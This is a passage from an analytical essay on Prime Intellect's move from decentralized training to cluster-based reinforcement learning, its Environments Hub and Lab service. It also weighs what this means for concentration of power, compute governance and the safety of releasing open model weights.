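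Neither the technical report nor Prime Intellect's announcement, *INTELLECT-3*, gives a reason for using one cluster. Slow connections would not have ruled out scattered machines. Sending the larger model's weights would have taken about 48 minutes at the speed INTELLECT-2 achieved. The trainers updated the model every 25 minutes, so contributors would have been about two updates behind, and the software accepted rollouts that spanned up to eight. The most likely explanation is convenience, since a trusted cluster did not need the relay servers, fingerprints and penalties that strangers' machines had required.

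In the announcement, the company said that INTELLECT-3's method of training on slightly outdated rollouts came from INTELLECT-2. Engineers had needed it to keep slow internet connections from delaying training. In a single cluster, it kept fast machines from waiting for the longest answers. Sending new weights to machines while they were still writing answers cut the time for each update by more than half.

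### The Environments Hub

To train a model with RL, a developer needs tasks and a way to score the model's attempts. An environment combines these with any tools the model may use. DeepDive, an environment the company used for INTELLECT-3, contains questions that require several steps of web research. The model can search, open pages and submit a final answer, which earns one point if correct and none otherwise. To test the environment, engineers trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on it, and the model's average score rose. A developer can also use an environment to evaluate a model, by recording the scores without training on them, or to generate worked examples.

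In August 2025, Prime Intellect opened the Environments Hub, a public library where anyone can publish reinforcement learning environments. By then, start-ups were building environments and selling them only to a few large labs. The company argued in *Environments Hub* (2025) that open models would fall further behind if the best environments stayed expensive and private.

Hagemann was more practical in an interview with Sequoia Capital, where he said that open-source projects each had their own versions of the same environments and that he wanted a standard. A shared library also let the company build services around the packages, so that developers could test an environment on all the leading models at once or plug it into a different trainer. He added that large firms might have capable engineers but nobody who could debug a GPU cluster, and that the company could do that work for them.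 His favorite example was Cursor, a maker of programming software that had trained a model inside its own product. He mentioned large-scale pre-training as the company's history and did not bring up training on scattered computers.

His October 2025 post for Prime Intellect, *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program*, which Plushcap credits to "Johannes", shows more of his earlier ambition and ends with the line "Let's open-source the tools to build superintelligence." Contributors had published over 400 environments in two months, and he promised hundreds of thousands of dollars to bring the total into the thousands. Beginners could earn $100 to $500 for an environment, and approved builders could earn $5,000 or more for a difficult one. Anyone who rebuilt an established test had to reproduce its known scores before being paid.

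The number of environments is a poor measure of progress. By October, reviewers had checked only about 80 of the 400. A later release, Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, advertises more than 365,000 environments, but that figure counts individual tasks, grouped into 23 sets. Many come from collections other researchers had already published. The company's achievement there was to make them all work with the same software.

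The Hub's contribution to INTELLECT-3 is also hard to isolate. When the Hub launched, The Decoder reported in *Prime Intellect launches an open platform for reinforcement learning environments* that the company planned to build the model with help from contributed environments, but Senghaas and colleagues used only a small part of the library. The environments they describe all appear under the company's own account, and most of the problems come from published datasets. Outsiders may have helped to write these environments, but INTELLECT-3 does not yet show that outside contributors can supply the kind of environments that frontier labs buy.

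### Has the case changed?

Hagemann's case can be read as moving from decentralized hardware to open tools. The company spread the training of INTELLECT-1 across continents, distributed only the generation of rollouts for INTELLECT-2, and did neither for INTELLECT-3. In 2024 it blamed the concentration of hardware for keeping people out of AI development, but when it launched the Hub, it named the infrastructure and cost of training and running models as the biggest barrier. A 2026 statement on the website of Intel Capital, the chip maker's investment arm, sums up the new position by saying that pre-training concentrated frontier AI in a handful of labs and that "RL breaks that open".

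The other reading is that open tools were always the larger part. The company has published its training code since OpenDiLoCo in 2024. When it launched SYNTHETIC-1, it asked outsiders for tasks and programs to check answers, as well as for machines. Jaghouar and colleagues ended their account of INTELLECT-2 by inviting people to write environments, which they considered ideal for an open-source community. The commitment has held with *INTELLECT-3*. Prime Intellect's model card lists licenses that let anyone use, change and sell the model, the training software and the environments.

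The second reading explains what the company kept, but it understates how much of the original plan the company abandoned. Under that plan, open software would join many people's machines into one network, and the contributors would own the results. As late as May 2025, Jaghouar and colleagues expected RL to allow training of models with hundreds of billions of parameters on scattered hardware. Six months later, the company trained its own 106-billion-parameter model without using any scattered hardware. It appears to have announced no model in 2026 trained across independent sites, and SYNTHETIC-2 seems to have been its last big public project on contributed machines. Its main launch of 2026 was Lab, a managed service for training models, which Prime Intellect opened to all customers in May.

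The change alters the argument's fourth premise from the claim that training can be spread out to the claim that a small company can afford to improve a model someone else has pre-trained. INTELLECT-3 is good evidence for the new claim. In early 2025 an H200 rented for $1.49 an hour on Prime Intellect's market, and at that price two months on 512 of them would cost about $1.1 million. Many firms could pay that, and they would not need volunteers.

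But the new version fits poorly with the third premise, that access to finished models is not enough if only a few can make them. Alibaba pre-trained the model behind INTELLECT-2, Z.ai pre-trained the one behind INTELLECT-3, and DeepSeek's R1 generated much of the fine-tuning data. Both INTELLECT models therefore depended on releases that these companies could stop making.

Some of the tools do not depend on open models. In August 2026 the company released Prime Agent, an open AI agent, and reported its headline result with Opus 5, a closed model from Anthropic. Anyone can inspect and modify the agent, but they would have to use a big lab's model to match that result.

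## Would it spread power, and could it be overseen?

### Who gains control

Jack Clark expected pooled computing to weaken the biggest AI companies. He wrote in Import AI in late 2024 that influence over AI belonged to whoever could raise the money for enough computers, and that distributed training could let collectives pool their resources "to compete with these giants". In April 2025, he predicted that new competitors would emerge as "loose federations of organizations" sharing computers around the world. He was thinking of INTELLECT-2, which then had 18 contributors in America, Australia and northern Europe. But his prediction depended on such models being good and earning money. INTELLECT-2 barely improved on the model it started from, and INTELLECT-3, which did better, was trained on a single cluster. Covenant AI's network is closer to what Clark described, though its 72-billion-parameter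 model was trained with roughly a thousandth of the computing used for a 2025 frontier model.

The main objection is cost. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that the new methods change how developers can use chips without reducing how many they need. Large companies can also copy any improvement that small ones make. The largest training runs already drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, and are forecast to draw 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much power, so Kryś and colleagues expect distributed training to strengthen the leading companies, which can now split a run between sites. They estimated that the most prominent decentralized-training start-ups, including Prime Intellect, had raised about $145 million in total. Weisser told Labenz in early 2025 that Microsoft alone was spending $80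 billion a year on data centers, which is about $145 million every 16 hours.

Prime Intellect now says a business can skip the most expensive stage of training and further train an existing model. Radical Ventures led the company's $130 million funding round in July 2026, and the venture arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell joined it. SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026) describes the business as a cloud platform for customizing open models. Prime Intellect reported more than 6,000 customers and annualized revenue of over $100 million.

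One of those customers, the financial software company Ramp, describes what it gained in *Building Fast & Accurate Agents with Prime-RL Post Training*. Ramp sells an AI agent that works with spreadsheets, and 17.8 percent of the agent's tool calls were searches for data. Ramp's engineers trained an open model with 35 billion parameters from Qwen, Alibaba's model family, to handle these searches. They generated artificial workbooks with known answers and added irrelevant sheets as decoys. The model had three tools and 15 turns to answer each question. It earned one point for an exact answer and small bonuses for speed and brevity.

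After about 26 hours of training, the accuracy of Ramp's model on new questions rose from 56.25 to 66.25 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, a much more expensive model from Anthropic, scored 61.88 percent and took about 37 percent longer. The comparison favored Ramp's model, which had trained on the same kind of artificial workbook, and Ramp ran every model with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Will Brown, who co-wrote the account, also works for Prime Intellect. Still, a ten-point gain from a day's training is useful to a business. Ramp will still depend on the big labs, because it plans to keep using frontier models for work that needs judgment.

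How much control such a customer has depends on what it owns. Prime Intellect's *Introducing Lab* (2026) promises "full control and ownership over your models". Lab, the company's training service, produces an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves without changing the base model itself, and the adapter is useless without that model. Prime Intellect's *Releasing Lab* (2026) lists 14 base models, from Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and Qwen, and describes how customers deploy their adapters through Prime Intellect's own service, which runs many customers' models on shared machines. The customer therefore owns only the last and smallest part of the model. Other companies, including one of the labs Hagemann wants to counter, decide whether to release a better base model next year.

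Customers do have some protection against Prime Intellect itself because they can move elsewhere, which gives them more control than relying on a supplier's promise would. The training software and the base models' weights are public, and Palazzolo, in *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*, places the company in "a very crowded market" of firms that help developers run open models.

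Nvidia is harder to avoid. It makes most of the chips, supplies some of the base models and has invested in Prime Intellect. Intel Capital's *Prime Intellect Raises $130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* lists Nvidia as a customer too. Weisser told Labenz that most of the AI industry's profits flowed to Nvidia, and that Prime Intellect hoped to help create competition in the software that ties developers to Nvidia's chips. He also said that chips had gone to many smaller cloud companies partly because no seller wants one overly powerful buyer. On that account, Nvidia and Hagemann both want many firms to train models, but their interests would diverge if the aim were also to spread control of the chips.

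Some of the benefit also goes to the big labs. Brown told Sequoia Capital that Prime Intellect works with many makers of data and environments, who use small training runs to find faults in their products before a frontier lab trains its next GPT or Claude model on them.

The company's favorite precedent is the early internet. When it announced Lab, it compared the big labs to AOL, which decided what its subscribers could reach until web browsers let anyone build anything. But a year earlier, Weisser had told The Cognitive Revolution that people had lost the internet to "platform monopolies", and that he didn't want the same to happen with superintelligence. Open standards helped new companies beat AOL but didn't stop some of them from becoming dominant.

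The founders originally planned for contributors to own and govern the models together, which was one answer to that problem. Intel Capital's version of the 2026 funding announcement instead says, "The company that owns that loop owns the model," referring to the training loop in which a firm releases a model, learns from its use and trains it again.

Under this arrangement, a firm with valuable data and a training budget gains some independence from the big labs, but its employees, its users and the public get no say in the model. The arrangement therefore does little to address Weisser's fear of mass exclusion.

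### Can governments still govern through chips?

Compute governance works because the strongest models have needed thousands of chips in data centers that are easy to find and belong to a few companies. A government that knows who has these data centers knows who could train a frontier model. It can inspect those companies, apply extra rules to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, or stop chips from reaching a rival country.

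Clark's newsletter gave two examples of how distributed training could upset this. Cloud companies can fairly easily report who is renting 5,000 GPUs, but tracking everyone who has 100 is much harder, and distributed training would let those people train models together. His second example was a company under export controls, such as China's DeepSeek, which could form a coalition with others also short of chips.

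Both examples are sound in principle, but neither offers a way to reach the frontier today. Covenant-72B's training run combined updates from at most 20 participants at a time. Twenty owners with 100 GPUs each would have 2,000 in total, whereas frontier developers use tens or hundreds of thousands. The same issue of Import AI carried evidence that export controls were working. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had said that his company's problem was never money but "the embargo on high-end chips". He estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. Pooling would help a company in that position only if it could find enough partners with chips to spare.

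Kryś and colleagues distinguish "distributed" training, which one organization coordinates across several sites, from "decentralised" training, which runs on a community's computers with no central coordinator. The distinction matters for oversight because a regulator can deal with a single organization however many sites it has, while a network with no coordinator might leave nobody to inspect, hold responsible or order to stop. They noted in 2025 that no training system had become fully decentralized, although some developers had made it their goal.

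Kryś and colleagues identify three risks. More groups could obtain strong capabilities. Governments could lose the ability to shut down a dangerous model. And developers could evade rules based on the total computing used in a training run by dividing the work among several cloud companies, none of which would see the whole run. They think such evasion is more feasible than before but don't claim to know how likely anyone is to try it.

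They conclude that because the new methods don't reduce the computing a model needs, export controls on chips remain useful and the largest companies will probably keep their lead. They propose faster work on detecting divided training runs by checking cloud customers' identities, monitoring large workloads and building safeguards into chips. They also suggest that export rules might cover the networking equipment inside servers and the speed of a chip's memory, and they call for a better estimate of how much computing power communities could pool. They take no position on whether decentralization is good or bad overall. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and society can build adequate defenses.

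Weisser told Labenz that trying to regulate computing was "extremely naive" and "extremely dangerous", and cited the physicist David Deutsch, who had compared it to regulating code or mathematics. He argues that restrictions drive computers to countries that are harder to observe, and that careful developers obey the rules while dangerous ones ignore them. His example was Bitcoin mining. Much of it took place in China until China banned it, and much then moved to the United States.

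That example weakens his case, because regulators can act in the United States. It does show that a ban in one country can move an activity instead of ending it. But very few manufacturers make chips for frontier AI, so the countries that control the supply can restrict buyers at home and abroad. Weisser also said that Clark had told supporters of compute governance to update their views. Clark made a milder claim in the newsletter, that distributed training would make many AI policies harder to carry out.

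Hagemann's own objection is narrower. He argues that even the largest labs will have no single location to guard, and he is probably right. But each of the 500-megawatt sites he expects would use as much electricity as 400,000 homes, by the estimate of household demand that Kryś and colleagues use, and the same company would own or rent them all. A regulator couldn't rely on guarding one building, but could still supervise the company.

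His own company has also become easier to supervise. INTELLECT-2 depended on machines that Prime Intellect controlled, and the company has since archived the protocol that might have replaced them. Lab's customers submit their training jobs to a service that Prime Intellect runs, so the company could check their identities and monitor large workloads much as any other cloud provider could. Intel Capital, one of its investors, still sees value in the older approach and has praised the company's ability to gather idle data-center computing from around the world for reinforcement learning. But a government can still regulate a company that coordinates such a network. The network Weisser once described to Labenz would be the hardest to regulate because, like Ethereum, it would keep running even if its founders wanted to stop it.

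### Is it safe to release the weights?

Weisser argued for publishing models so that outsiders could find and fix their faults. He told Labenz that he would want this for any system that handled health care or taught children. He pointed to the open software beneath the internet and blockchains, which has become safer because so many people try to break it. He thought the world would be far safer if every frontier model were open, and that closed models should face stricter regulation, including deep inspection by outsiders.

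Labenz agreed that researchers needed better access but doubted the comparison between models and software. A programmer can read source code and work out what it will do, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can yet read well enough to guarantee how the model will behave. Labenz had invested a little in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of open models, and he thought this research was only beginning to explain how models work. Inspection therefore offers less assurance than Weisser suggested, although researchers can do far more when they have the weights.

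When volunteers repair a fault in open software, most users want the repaired version, but someone who wants to misuse an open model has good reason to keep the unrepaired version.

Labenz's stronger objection was that nobody can recall a published model if later training makes it dangerous. He cited DeepSeek's work on R1, which had just shown that further training could make existing mid-sized open models much better at reasoning. He thought their makers would never have predicted the scores those models reached. He added that society had so far been protected mainly because the available models were not very powerful.

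Prime Intellect's later business makes this objection more serious. The company tells customers that they can train a published model to do things it could not do before, and Ramp's experience supports that. Nobody who tests an open model before its release can know what later users will teach it. Hagemann told Sequoia that members of the company's research residency had built cybersecurity environments for its public library. Brown explained that in many such environments, a model searches a computer system for a hidden flaw. That skill is useful to people who attack networks as well as those who defend them.

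Weisser replies that defenders need capable AI too, and he supports developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. Defenders do not necessarily need the weights, since they could use a closed model through its maker's service. But they would then depend on the maker's permission and prices, which Hagemann and Weisser want to avoid. The disagreement is over whether that dependence is worse than giving attackers a model that nobody can withdraw.

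METAGENE-1, the wastewater model, was the founders' best example of avoiding this choice. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which monitors for new pathogens, did the scientific work with other research partners. Prime Intellect supplied computing power and helped with the training. The model is limited to 512 tokens, each a short piece of genetic sequence, so it can't write a whole genome. Labenz called it almost the exact opposite of putting an expert virologist in everybody's pocket.

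Biosecurity researchers had told Weisser that they were excited about monitoring for pathogens at many more sites. Open weights would let each site run the model without asking permission, which is a good reason to publish it. But METAGENE-1's safety comes from its narrow purpose and short limit, not from its openness. The limit also holds only for the model as released, so Labenz's concern about later training applies here too, though much less strongly than to a general model.

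When Labenz asked which other projects had the same protective qualities as METAGENE-1, Weisser suggested a model of a living cell and an autonomous AI scientist that would work with people. The cell model might stay narrow, but a general AI scientist could not, because its value would lie in handling whatever problem a researcher gave it. Labenz doubted that such a system could share METAGENE-1's built-in safety. Weisser proposed human supervision and gradual release, with testing at each stage. Those precautions are sensible when the developer runs the model as a service, but someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore them. INTELLECT-3, trained for mathematics, coding and web research, is also much closer to the general scientist than to METAGENE-1. METAGENE-1 therefore shows that some open models are very safe, but offers little support for publishing the kind of model Hagemann's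 case depends on.

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency blamed the lower cost of attacks largely on widely available hacking frameworks used with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Security testers originally developed such frameworks to help organizations find their own weaknesses.

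The warning supports Labenz on an important point. Kryś and colleagues argued in 2025 that publishing weights does not by itself spread capabilities very widely, because running models at scale still takes expensive, specialized computers. If open models are now cheap enough to lower the cost of hacking, that barrier has weakened, at least for cyberattacks.

But the agency also named illegal resellers, which provide unauthorized access to models over the internet, so attackers were able to use models whose weights were secret. A model's owner can cut off a reseller's account after finding it, which isn't possible with a downloaded copy. The agency added that the attackers were exploiting known kinds of weakness, and that their tools gave them no abilities beyond a typical attacker's. Organizations that kept up basic security could still protect themselves. Weisser's defenders could therefore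 handle the kind of damage done so far. The agency's assurance doesn't extend to a future open model that can find weaknesses nobody has seen before.
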